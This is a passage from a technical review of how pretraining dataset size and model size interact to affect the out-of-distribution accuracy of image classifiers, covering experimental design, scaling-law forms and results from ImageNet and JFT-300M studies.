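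The solution is to vary training length too, giving each combination of dataset size and model size, for example, a short, a medium and a long run. Each length needs its own run because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run. In common schedules, the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, falls gradually to near zero by the end of the run.

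This third dimension lets the experimenter answer two different questions. Comparing datasets at equal steps shows what distinct images add when the computation for a given network is fixed. Comparing each dataset at its own best length shows what they add when computation is no constraint. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, take the second approach. They define the result for each model size and each amount of unique data as the lowest loss that any tested training setup achieves, and they treat the number of epochs as one of the settings to tune. (*Loss* is the error score that training tries to reduce.)

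In an example of the first comparison, Steiner and colleagues trained ViTs for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k and 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k, or roughly 390 million samples in each case. The ImageNet-21k models did significantly better when transferred to 19 other tasks, but the difference was much less clear on ImageNet's own validation images. Training ten times longer on ImageNet-21k improved the results further. ImageNet-21k also has about 20,000 more classes, so the experiment controls for training length but not for the number of classes.

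### Tune regularisation in every cell

*Regularisation* discourages a network from memorising its training images, for example by switching off random parts of it during training (dropout). *Augmentation* randomly alters the images, for example by changing their colours or blending two of them. Both can partly substitute for data. Steiner and colleagues trained their ViTs with 28 combinations of regularisation and augmentation settings. Their best models trained on ImageNet-1k were about as accurate as the same networks pretrained without these techniques on ImageNet-21k, which has ten times as many images. They report that both approaches took about the same computation to reach the same accuracy.

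The best regularisation and augmentation setting depends on the combination of dataset and model size. On ImageNet-1k, any regularisation or augmentation helped. On ImageNet-21k with 30 epochs, it hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 epochs, it helped more of them but still hurt the smaller ones.

Using one augmentation setting for the whole grid would therefore bias the estimated effect of data. Strong augmentation would help the small-data models and hold back many of the large-data ones, so data would seem to matter less than it does. Without augmentation, the small-data models would overfit more than necessary, so data would seem to matter more than it does. In either case, a sign of the bias is that the estimate changes when the experimenter repeats the grid with a different setting.

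The remedy is to try the same range of training settings in every cell and keep the best run. For language models, *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) selects the run with the lowest loss for each combination of model size and data before fitting any formula. Tuning can make a large difference. Xu and colleagues trained a language model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens (pieces of text) and got a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay. Tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together lowered the loss to 3.42. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept these settings fixed throughout their grid, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

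Tuning every cell takes a lot of compute. Videau and colleagues avoided a search by using published formulas that set the learning rate and batch size from the model size and the amount of data. An image experiment could similarly tune a few of the cells that need the least compute and interpolate, although the formula would need checking in at least one that needs much more.

The experimenter should choose settings on held-out in-distribution images, never on the shifted test sets. Otherwise the cell with the most trials has the most chances to score well on the shifted test sets by luck. Steiner and colleagues reserved 1% of the ImageNet-1k training images for this kind of selection.

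### Fix the adaptation, repeat the runs and test several shifts

Models pretrained on other classes need fine-tuning before they can classify ImageNet images, and the fine-tuning method can itself create differences between models. If researchers search carefully for the large network's learning rate but use a default for the small one, the effect of the extra tuning will look like an effect of parameter count. One sign of this problem is that the gap between the networks changes when both use another fine-tuning recipe. Djolonga and colleagues prevented it by choosing the fine-tuning settings with a fixed rule, the BiT HyperRule. Steiner and colleagues gave every model the same short search over two or three learning rates.

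Test images also need the same preparation for every model. Djolonga and colleagues tried eight test resolutions from 64 to 768 pixels and found that higher resolution improved many models on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. If an experiment tested its larger networks at a higher resolution, the gain from resolution would look like an effect of model size.

Each cell also needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed should change the subset of images as well as the network's starting values, since one small subset may happen to be unusually good. If runs of the same cell have a standard deviation of σ and the experimenter averages *r* runs per cell, then in a grid of two dataset sizes and two model sizes, the average effect of data has a standard error of σ/√*r*. The difference between the effect of data in the large model and in the small one has a standard error of 2σ/√*r*, so measuring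 it equally precisely takes four times as many runs. If σ is 1 point and there are three runs per cell, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so a difference of 9 points would be clear, but one of 2 points could easily be chance.

Finally, the experimenter should evaluate every model on several shifted test sets and analyse each set separately. On a test as hard as ImageNet-A, accuracy climbs steeply once a model rises above chance, which can make extra pretraining images seem to help only the large networks. Near-chance accuracy at several combinations of dataset size and model size is a sign of this problem.

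### Reading a two-by-two grid

The following invented example gives the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of four models.

| | Little data | Much data | Effect of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Large model | 41% | 58% | 17 points |
| Effect of parameters | 1 point | 10 points | |

Extra data adds 8 points to the small model's accuracy and 17 to the large model's. Extra parameters add 1 point with little data and 10 with much data. The *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other. Here it is 9 points, whether calculated from the effects of data (17 − 8) or of parameters (10 − 1). It can also be calculated directly from the four accuracies, as 58 − 48 − 41 + 40.

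Suppose a developer gains 18 points by moving from the small model with little data to the large model with much data. If the developer adds the data first, data contributes 8 points and parameters contribute 10, which suggests that parameters matter slightly more. If the developer enlarges the model first, parameters contribute 1 point and data contributes 17. The conclusion therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the four models are the same.

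A common compromise is to average each factor's gain over both orders, which gives data (8 + 17)/2 = 12.5 points and parameters (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Game theorists call this the *Shapley value*. The total gain of 18 points consists of 8 that data produces alone, 1 that parameters produce alone, and 9 that appear only when both increase. Averaging divides those 9 points equally. It would also be reasonable to divide them in proportion to the separate effects, which would give 16 points to data and 2 to parameters. The four accuracies give no reason to prefer either rule, so there is no unique split.

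Most decisions don't require dividing the total gain between data and model size. A developer who already has the large network needs to know that more data adds 17 points, and one who has to keep the small network needs to know that it adds 8. A study should therefore publish the result for every combination of dataset size and model size it tests. If it also gives a single number for each factor, it should state the rule used to calculate that number.

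### How the interaction depends on the scale

The 9-point interaction is measured in percentage points of accuracy, but the same results can also be expressed as ratios of error rates. With more pretraining data, the small model's error falls from 60% to 52%, a factor of 0.87, and the large model's error falls from 59% to 42%, a factor of 0.71. These factors would be equal if there were no interaction on the ratio scale. Dividing 0.71 by 0.87 gives 0.82, so the large model's error is 18% lower than it would be if more data had reduced both models' errors by the same proportion.

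In that example both scales show that data helps the large model more, but the two can give different results. Suppose instead that data raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 70% and a large one's from 60% to 80%. The small model gains 30 points and the large one 20, so the interaction is −10 points. But the error halves in both, from 60% to 30% and from 40% to 20%, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. On the logit scale, which is used to calculate effective robustness, the effects are 1.25 and 0.98, so data again helps the small model more.

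A claim that data and parameters "reinforce each other" should therefore specify the measurement scale. If an interaction appears on one scale but not on another, a study should report both results.

### State effects per doubling

The average effect of data (12.5 points) is more than twice that of parameters (5.5 points), but the two increases may differ in size. Suppose that "much data" means 16 times as many images, while the large model has only twice as many parameters as the small one. Data then adds about 3.1 points for each of four doublings, while parameters add 5.5 points for a single doubling, so parameters have the larger effect per doubling.

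Comparing effects per doubling puts the two factors on a common footing, and it lets readers compare grids that cover different ranges. With more than four cells, an experimenter can estimate them by fitting

accuracy = *c* + *p* · *n* + *q* · *d* + *r* · *n* · *d*,

where *n* and *d* are the numbers of doublings of parameters and data, counted from the middle of the grid. Here *p* is the gain from doubling the parameters at a middling amount of data, *q* is the gain from doubling the data at a middling model size, and *r* is the interaction. Each doubling of the model changes the value of a data doubling by *r* points. If the experimenter counted from the smallest model and dataset instead, *p* and *q* would describe the effects in that corner and could look quite different.

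Gains per doubling usually shrink as models and datasets grow, so an average over four doublings may overstate the gain from a fifth. Doubling the data also doesn't cost the same as doubling the parameters.

### Two joint scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. In the additive form, the error *E* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* images is

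*E* = *e* + *A*/*N<sup>a</sup>* + *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>*.

The constant *e* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error due to limited model size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The experimenter estimates *e*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from the grid.

Rosenfeld and colleagues built their formula for image classification around this additive form and fitted it to 49 combinations of model and dataset size on ImageNet. When they fitted it only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and at most an eighth of the images, it predicted the errors of the larger combinations to within 4.5% on average. Language-model researchers call the additive form the Chinchilla law, after the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) still start from it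 for ViTs on ImageNet-1k, using four to six model sizes and five or six dataset sizes for each fit.

Doubling the data changes only the third term, so the reduction in error is

*B*/*D<sup>b</sup>* − *B*/(2*D*)*<sup>b</sup>* = (1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>) · *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>*.

The model size *N* does not appear in this expression. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the error by (1 − 2<sup>−*a*</sup>) · *A*/*N<sup>a</sup>*, which doesn't contain *D*. Under the additive law, extra data therefore removes the same number of percentage points of error from a small network as from a large one, and the interaction in error is zero whatever the values of the five constants. In the invented example with accuracies of 40, 48, 41 and 58%, the law could match the first three, but it would then have to predict 41 + 8 = 49% for the fourth.

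A good fit of the additive law is therefore weak evidence that data and parameters act independently, unless the experimenter has also tried a formula that allows an interaction. The law includes diminishing returns, since error levels off at *e* + *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>* as the network grows. It also produces an interaction when error reductions are measured as ratios. If more data removes 6 points of error from both a model with 60% error and one with 40%, the relative reductions are 10% and 15%. The complete formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues even allows some interaction in absolute error, because it adjusts the additive law so that predicted error never exceeds that of random guessing.

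Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, proposed a nested form in which the two terms combine before an outer exponent applies:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N<sub>c</sub>*/*N*)<sup>*α<sub>N</sub>*/*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup> + *D<sub>c</sub>*/*D*]<sup>*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>.

Here *L* is the loss of a language model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training set. The fit gave *α<sub>N</sub>* = 0.076 and *α<sub>D</sub>* = 0.103. The constants *N<sub>c</sub>* and *D<sub>c</sub>* depend on how the text is split into tokens. With unlimited data the formula reduces to (*N<sub>c</sub>*/*N*)<sup>*α<sub>N</sub>*</sup>, and with unlimited parameters to (*D<sub>c</sub>*/*D*)<sup>*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>. The formula has no constant like *e*, so an image experiment with ambiguous labels would need to add one.

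To find the gain from doubling each factor, let *s* be the share of the sum in brackets that comes from the data term. Doubling the data halves that term and so multiplies the loss by

(1 − *s*/2)<sup>*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the other term by 2<sup>−*α<sub>N</sub>*/*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>, which is about 0.6, and so multiplies the loss by

(1 − 0.4 · (1 − *s*))<sup>*α<sub>D</sub>*</sup>.

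With the fitted exponents, the gains are as follows.

| What limits the model | *s* | Loss reduction from doubling data | Loss reduction from doubling parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only data | 1 | 6.9% | 0% |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Only parameters | 0 | 0% | 5.1% |

Enlarging the network shrinks the parameter term, which raises *s* and increases the benefit of the next doubling of data. The nested law therefore includes a positive interaction by construction, while the additive law excludes one, so neither formula is an impartial test of whether an interaction exists.

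### What the language-model grids show

Videau and colleagues combine the two forms in a single formula:

*L* = (*A*/*N<sup>a</sup>* + *B*/*D<sup>b</sup>*)<sup>*k*</sup> + *e*.

With *k* = 1 this is the additive law, and any other value gives an interaction, so estimating *k* from the data can show whether one is present. On a grid of 404 language-model runs, the additive law was accurate in the middle but made systematic errors in the corners, where a large model had little data or a small model had much. Adding the exponent *k* cut the average prediction error from 1.48% to 0.47% for larger models and from 1.98% to 0.88% for more data. An estimate that assumed neither law also showed that increasing both factors mostly lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) independently estimates *k* at about 0.41, well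 below 1.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when models made many passes over limited data. They tuned each combination of five model sizes and four amounts of unique text, and found that having less text hurt larger models more. They attribute this to small models lacking the capacity to use extra text that large models can benefit from. They also fitted several laws to the results for the three smaller amounts of text and used them to predict the results for the largest. The additive law's typical error was 0.031, compared with 0.006 for a law with an interaction and the same number of fitted constants.

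These results are about the loss of language models, not the OOD accuracy of image classifiers. They are a good reason to allow for an interaction when analysing an image grid, but they can't be used to estimate its size. The papers also define *D* differently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* counts the tokens seen during training, while Xu and colleagues count unique tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues count distinct images, but they trained for a fixed number of epochs, so the number of samples seen grew in proportion. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) handles repeated data by giving training length its own term and exponent.

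The algebra of the additive law also shows why balanced designs fail. If the number of images is always *k* times the number of parameters and the two exponents are equal, the law becomes

*E* = *e* + (*A* + *B*/*k<sup>a</sup>*)/*N<sup>a</sup>*.

The runs determine only the sum in brackets. A large *A* with a small *B* fits exactly as well as the reverse, although the first would mean that the error comes mostly from limited model size and the second that it comes mostly from limited data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains serious when the exponents are only close, as they usually are in practice. In the paper's experiments with small language models, designs with more varied combinations of size and data gave better predictions for new models in 97.3% of comparisons. Of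 the 24 published designs it checked, 13 didn't vary the ratio of data to parameters enough to pass its test. Adding an interaction term makes the problem worse, because the same runs then have to determine more constants.

### How often downstream fits fail

A formula that predicts pretraining loss well may still fail to predict accuracy on a particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study to see how performance on each changed as pretraining loss fell. Performance on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend.

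The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On a reading-comprehension test, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a study with a wider range found one.

The failure rate for image classifiers may well be lower. Accuracy on most of the ImageNet shifts closely follows ImageNet accuracy, so there is some reason to expect regular scaling on those shifts. Camelyon17-WILDS is a counterexample, because ID accuracy hardly predicts OOD accuracy on it. An experimenter should therefore plot the OOD accuracy of every cell before fitting a law, fit each shifted test set separately, and hold out the largest models to check the predictions. If the fit fails, the differences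 between neighbouring cells still measure the effects of data and parameters within the range of the grid.

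## Supervised pretraining from ImageNet to JFT-300M

Between 2019 and 2021, Google researchers ran several experiments on data and model size using networks pretrained on class labels. Djolonga and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a factorial grid. They drew five subsets of ImageNet-21k, ranging from 1.28 million images to all 13 million, and trained on each for five lengths, from about 112,000 to 1.12 million steps. They compared a ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) with a ResNet-101x3 (401 million). Because all the subsets came from one collection, the number of images varied without a change in their source.

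Every network then went through the same fine-tuning on ImageNet, so even those with the smallest pretraining set were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images before the test. The grid therefore measures what extra pretraining images add for a network that is also trained on ImageNet.

The tests were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. Each video set also has a strict score, which counts a frame as correct only if the network correctly classifies that frame and the ten frames on either side. This makes eight scores in all.

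Djolonga and colleagues report that error on shifted images fell by 20–30% between the shortest run on the smallest dataset and the longest run on the largest. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the ResNet-101x3 reduced it by 5–20%. Individual results varied more widely than these summary figures. In the first comparison, the reductions ranged from 14.0% on the strict YouTube-BB score to 38.7% on ImageNet-C, and in the second, the results ranged from a slight increase in error to a 30.5% reduction. The first comparison also changes both the number of images and the number of training steps, each by a factor of ten.

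### Reading the grid one factor at a time

The published results for three of the dataset sizes and three of the training lengths make it possible to examine each factor separately. Djolonga and colleagues report the ResNet-101x3's errors relative to its run with the least data and shortest training, and the percentage by which its errors are lower than the ResNet-50's. The table combines these figures to put both networks on one scale for ImageNet-V2, with the ResNet-101x3's error in that run set to 100.

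| Network | Pretraining images | 112,000 steps | 457,000 steps | 1.12 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.2 million | 96 | 89 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 13 million | 94 | 90 | 83 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 1.28 million | 100 | 98 | 105 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 5.2 million | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 13 million | 74 | 67 | 68 |

On ImageNet-V2, increasing both the number of images and the number of training steps lowers the ResNet-101x3's error from 100 to 68. Increasing only the images, with steps held at 112,000, lowers the error to 74, while increasing only the steps, with images held at 1.28 million, raises it to 105. Most of the gain therefore comes from the images, as it does on the other tests. On ImageNet-A, more images alone reduce the error by 20.7%, more steps alone by 0.3%, and both together by 31.6%.

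Training length still matters, because a network needs enough steps to benefit from a large dataset. With 13 million images, going from 112,000 to 457,000 steps lowers the error of the ResNet-101x3 from 74 to 67. The ResNet-50 needs even more steps. At 457,000 steps it does no better with 13 million images than with 5.2 million, but at 1.12 million steps it does. An experiment that stopped at 457,000 steps would therefore miss the benefit of the additional images for the ResNet-50.

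*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ResNets and the fine-tuning recipe used in this grid, describes the same problem. In a standard ImageNet run, the network processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. With a run of that length, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k did worse on ImageNet than one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and it did better only with a longer run. On JFT-300M, a ResNet-101x3 seemed to make no progress over a window of eight GPU-weeks, but it clearly improved over eight GPU-months.

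### Why long training hurt the larger network

When the ResNet-101x3 is pretrained on 5.2 million images, its error on ImageNet-V2 falls from 80 to 72 as training gets longer, then rises back to 80 in the longest run. The same pattern appears in all eight scores. Djolonga and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause.

The number of repetitions makes this plausible. In the longest run, the network processes about 1.15 billion images, counting repeats, which is roughly 900 passes over the smallest subset and 220 over the middle one, but only 88 over the full dataset. With the full dataset, the ResNet-101x3 kept improving on most of the tests and did not get noticeably worse on the others.

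This problem mostly didn't affect the ResNet-50. With 5.2 million images, its error was lower after the longest run than after the middle-length run on six of the eight scores. The larger network has 17 times as many parameters and can memorise more, so it needs more distinct images to benefit from the same number of steps. With 1.28 million images and the longest schedule, the two networks are equally accurate on ImageNet-V2, but this comparison understates the benefit of the extra parameters because that schedule suits the larger network badly. When each network is trained for its own best length on 1.28 million images, the larger one has about 6% less error.

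### Images against parameters

The next table compares the two factors on six test sets, with all runs at 457,000 steps. Each entry is a percentage reduction in error, calculated from the published results.

| Test set | 10 times the images, ResNet-50 | 10 times the images, ResNet-101x3 | 17 times the parameters, 1.28 million images | 17 times the parameters, 13 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
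| ImageNet-V2 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 8.9 | 24.8 |
| ObjectNet | 8.9 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.3 | 27.0 | 3.1 | 24.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 12.2 | 31.1 | 11.4 | 30.5 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 11.6 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 25.3 |
| YouTube-BB | 8.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 10.8 |

More images help the large network more than the small one on every test set. On ImageNet-A, using ten times as many images hardly helps the ResNet-50 but cuts the ResNet-101x3's errors by more than a quarter. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the gap in benefit, which remains on ImageNet-V2 when each combination of network and dataset size is trained for the length that works best for it.

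The data grew by 3.3 doublings and the parameters by 4.1, so the columns should be compared per doubling. On ImageNet-V2, doubling the number of images removes about 5% of the small network's errors and 11% of the large network's. Doubling the number of parameters removes about 2% of the errors with 1.28 million images and 7% with 13 million. On all six test sets, doubling the images removes a larger share of errors than doubling the parameters, whether the comparison starts from the small network with 1.28 million images or ends at the large network with 13 million.

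The parameter columns also reflect the larger network's additional computation per image. Each result is a single figure without an error estimate, so differences of a point or two are too small to interpret reliably.

Djolonga and colleagues repeated the grid with subsets of JFT-300M, again with 1.28 to 13 million images. Here the effects of dataset size and model size are closer. On ImageNet-V2 at 457,000 steps, doubling the images removes about 4% of the ResNet-50's errors and 5% of the ResNet-101x3's, and doubling the parameters removes almost exactly the same shares. In the longest runs, dataset size again has the larger effect. Doubling the images removes 8% of errors at the small end of the grid and 11% at the large end, compared with 4% and 6% for doubling the parameters. Which factor matters more can therefore depend on how long the networks train.

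The interaction is also weaker on JFT. In the longest runs, the larger network reduces the error on ImageNet-V2 by 16.4% with 1.28 million images and by 23.8% with 13 million. The corresponding reductions with ImageNet-21k are −0.1% and 18.0%. Long training on a small subset did much less harm on JFT, so the larger network had less harm to offset. On YouTube-BB the interaction reverses, and the larger network reduces the error by 9.7% with the smallest subset and by 6.5% with the largest.

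All these figures are reductions in OOD error. The published grid omits accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, so it can't show how much effective robustness changed. Some of the gains are very likely general improvements in accuracy. Djolonga and colleagues ranked 39 published models by accuracy, and the rankings on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.99. For ObjectNet the correlation was 0.84, so more of the gain there could come from something other than ordinary accuracy.

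### Object size, position and rotation

Djolonga and colleagues built a synthetic test called SI-Score to find out why the larger networks trained on more data did better. They cut 614 objects, spanning 62 classes, out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 nature backgrounds without prominent objects, producing about 612,000 images. One part of the test changes only the object's size, from 1% to 100% of the picture. Another moves the object across a grid of 441 positions. The third rotates it in steps of 20 degrees, at four sizes.

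Robustness is measured by how evenly a network performs. For rotation, the score is the accuracy at each angle divided by the accuracy at the best angle, so a network whose accuracy didn't change with rotation would score 100% at every angle. On objects turned by 120 degrees, the ResNet-101x3 scored 46.9% when pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet-21k images and 60.1% when pretrained on 13 million. The same increase in data raised the ResNet-50's score from 51.5% to 53.0%.

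At that angle, the larger network was therefore less even than the smaller one with little data but more even with a lot. Extra parameters helped the network become tolerant of rotation only when it had a larger dataset to learn from, which fits the interaction in the main grid. The JFT networks show the same pattern at that angle.

Small objects gained the most from additional pretraining images. Djolonga and colleagues write that this effect was stronger in the larger network, but in their ImageNet-21k figures the larger network gained slightly less. With more images, accuracy on the smallest objects rose from 39.7% to 53.8% of the network's best accuracy for the ResNet-50, and from 47.3% to 59.5% for the larger ResNet-101x3. The larger network's accuracy still varied less with object size at both dataset sizes. Accuracy near the edges of the picture also caught up with accuracy in the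 middle as the dataset grew, more so in the larger network.

SI-Score measures behaviour, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the networks compute internally. It does suggest that scale helps the networks handle specific, recognisable variations. ObjectNet contains many objects in unusual positions and orientations, so part of the gain on ObjectNet could well come from better handling of such variations.

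### Vision Transformers and ResNets at three scales

Bhojanapalli and colleagues covered a much wider range, testing ViTs with 86 to 632 million parameters and ResNets with 23 to 965 million, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of six of the ten networks on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
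|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 21.9% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 17.9% | 40.6% | 65.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not tested | 40.0% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 million | 21.5% | 26.8% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 24.5% | 35.9% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 25.8% | 39.7% | 68.5% |

When pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone, ViT-L/16 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ordinary ImageNet images. The larger ViT with 32-pixel patches also did worse than its smaller counterpart. With ImageNet-21k, ViT-L/16 scored 2.7 points higher than ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-R, and with JFT-300M it scored 12.3 points higher. Larger ResNets did better than smaller ones with all three pretraining datasets, but the gain was far greater with JFT-300M.

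For networks pretrained on JFT-300M, error fell along a fairly regular curve as model size increased, and it fell faster for ViTs than for ResNets. For each architecture, the slope was similar across test sets. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ViTs' scaling advantage disappeared on most test sets, with the exception of ImageNet-C. How much extra parameters reduce error therefore depends on both the architecture and the pretraining data.

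Bhojanapalli and colleagues took already trained ViTs from Dosovitskiy and colleagues and ResNets from Kolesnikov and colleagues, so differences between the two families could also come from the training recipes. The poor results of large ViTs on ImageNet-1k are especially weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Steiner and colleagues gained a lot from regularisation and augmentation on that dataset.

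The models also differ in patch size. When pretrained on JFT-300M, ViT-L/32 scored 22.8% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scored 25.5%, although ViT-L/32 has more than three times as many parameters. A regression of accuracy on parameter count would not account for this advantage of smaller patches unless it also included computation per image.

The largest problem is that the three pretraining sets are different collections. When ResNet-50x1 moved from ImageNet-21k to JFT-300M, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 53.0% to 51.3% on ImageNet-C, but rose by almost 9 points on ImageNet-R. This split would be odd if only the number of images had changed. JFT-300M may contain more pictures that resemble paintings and toys. The columns of the table therefore show the effect of changing the collection, including its size.

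### ObjectNet results for the same ResNets

Kolesnikov and colleagues also tested the ResNets on ObjectNet in their own study. The following accuracies come from a version in which each picture is cropped to a single object, because cropping removes much of ObjectNet's clutter and the uncropped results probably contain a misprint. Their JFT-300M figures for ResNet-101x1 repeat those for ResNet-101x3.

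| Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 35.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-101x1 | 37.4% | 46.1% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50x3 | 38.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 40.2% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 41.6% | 52.8% | 63.8% |

Accuracy rises by 28.7 points from the top left of this table to the bottom right. Changing only the pretraining set adds 7.4 points, and changing only the network adds 6.5. The remaining 14.8 points, more than half of the gain, appear only when both change. Kolesnikov and colleagues concluded that data and networks should grow together. They point out that someone who tested only the ResNet-50x1 might decide that more data had stopped helping.

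Between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, doubling the data helps more than doubling the parameters, as in the grid of Djolonga and colleagues. Doubling the data adds 1.9 points for the smallest network and 3.2 for the largest, while doubling the parameters adds 1.2 points with ImageNet-1k and 2.1 with ImageNet-21k. Between ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, doubling the parameters helps more. It adds 2.1 points with ImageNet-21k and 3.9 with JFT-300M, while doubling the data adds only 0.2 points for the smallest network and 2.5 for the largest.

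The simplest explanation is diminishing returns. JFT-300M has about 21 times as many images as ImageNet-21k, which is more than a small network can use. JFT-300M's noisier labels and different classes could also contribute. In either case, a finding that dataset size matters more than model size, or the reverse, holds only for the range of sizes tested.

Kolesnikov and colleagues checked whether test images in the pretraining data had inflated their results. They found 6,470 near-duplicates of ImageNet validation images in JFT-300M, but removing the duplicated images from the test set changed accuracy only from 87.8% to 87.9%. Memorised test images are therefore unlikely to explain JFT-300M's advantage on ImageNet, though this check did not include ObjectNet.

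They also tested reliance on backgrounds, a common spurious feature (a cue that correlates with a class in training but doesn't define it). They pasted 81 objects onto 41 backgrounds, many of them unlikely places for the object, such as underwater or in a kitchen. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, accuracy on these pictures levelled off even as accuracy on ImageNet rose. Larger networks with more pretraining data kept improving on both. Increasing network size without adding data did little to reduce the dependence on background.

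These ObjectNet results come from the same networks as the ResNet results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent. Djolonga and colleagues trained their own networks but followed the same recipe, and some of these researchers had also worked on *Big Transfer*. The agreement among the three studies confirms the pattern on more test sets, but it is little evidence that another laboratory using a different recipe would find it.

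### Why parameters can help when the data stay fixed

In classical statistics, a model with many more parameters than training examples should overfit. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, showed mathematically that extra parameters can nevertheless improve accuracy on shifted data. They studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. An input **x** with *n*<sub>0</sub> dimensions passes through a layer of *n*<sub>1</sub> units with random weights *W*, which produces the features

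*f* = σ(*W***x** / √*n*<sub>0</sub>),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights *W* never change. Training only fits the *n*<sub>1</sub> output weights to *m* examples, whose targets are a linear function of **x** plus noise. The number of features thus plays the role of model size. The shift changes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, while the rule that links inputs to targets stays the same.

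The expected squared error is the sum of a bias and a variance. The bias is the error of the average prediction over many random draws of the training set, the noise and *W*. The variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. When *n*<sub>1</sub> is close to *m*, the network can only just fit its training examples, and small changes in the examples or in *W* greatly change its predictions. Beyond that point, adding features makes the predictions more stable, which reduces the variance.

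Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, with more features than examples and almost no regularisation, neither the bias nor the variance on shifted data rises as features are added. (For the bias, they assume that the shift doesn't reduce the overall scale of the inputs' effect in a particular way, which holds automatically if training and test inputs have the same scale.) The shifted and unshifted errors also lie on a straight line,

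*E*<sub>shifted</sub> = *E*<sub>0</sub> + *s* · *E*<sub>unshifted</sub>,

where neither *E*<sub>0</sub> nor *s* depends on the number of features. For a "hard" shift, roughly one that makes the inputs vary more in directions where the training inputs varied little, *s* is at least 1. Subtracting the unshifted error from both sides gives the gap,

*E*<sub>shifted</sub> − *E*<sub>unshifted</sub> = *E*<sub>0</sub> + (*s* − 1) · *E*<sub>unshifted</sub>.

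The gap shrinks as additional features reduce the unshifted error. Suppose *s* is 1.5, *E*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, and these features lower the unshifted error from 0.4 to 0.2. The shifted error then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the gap from 0.3 to 0.2. But both networks lie on the same line, so measures like effective robustness would not change. This fits the results for published ResNets, where larger versions were more accurate on ImageNet-V2 but no further above the baseline.

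The theory has limits as an explanation of real classifiers. The first layer of the network it studies doesn't learn, and in the limit of very large *n*<sub>0</sub>, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *m* that the proofs use, the network can only learn linear functions. Near *n*<sub>1</sub> = *m*, adding features makes the error worse. Tuning regularisation on shifted data removes this peak in error, but a peak remains after tuning on unshifted data, which is usually the only kind available.

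The theory shows that extra parameters can help at a fixed amount of data, but whether they do in a deep network also depends on how it trains. When pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, even though ViT-L/16 has hundreds of times more parameters than there were training images.

### Self-supervised families and distillation

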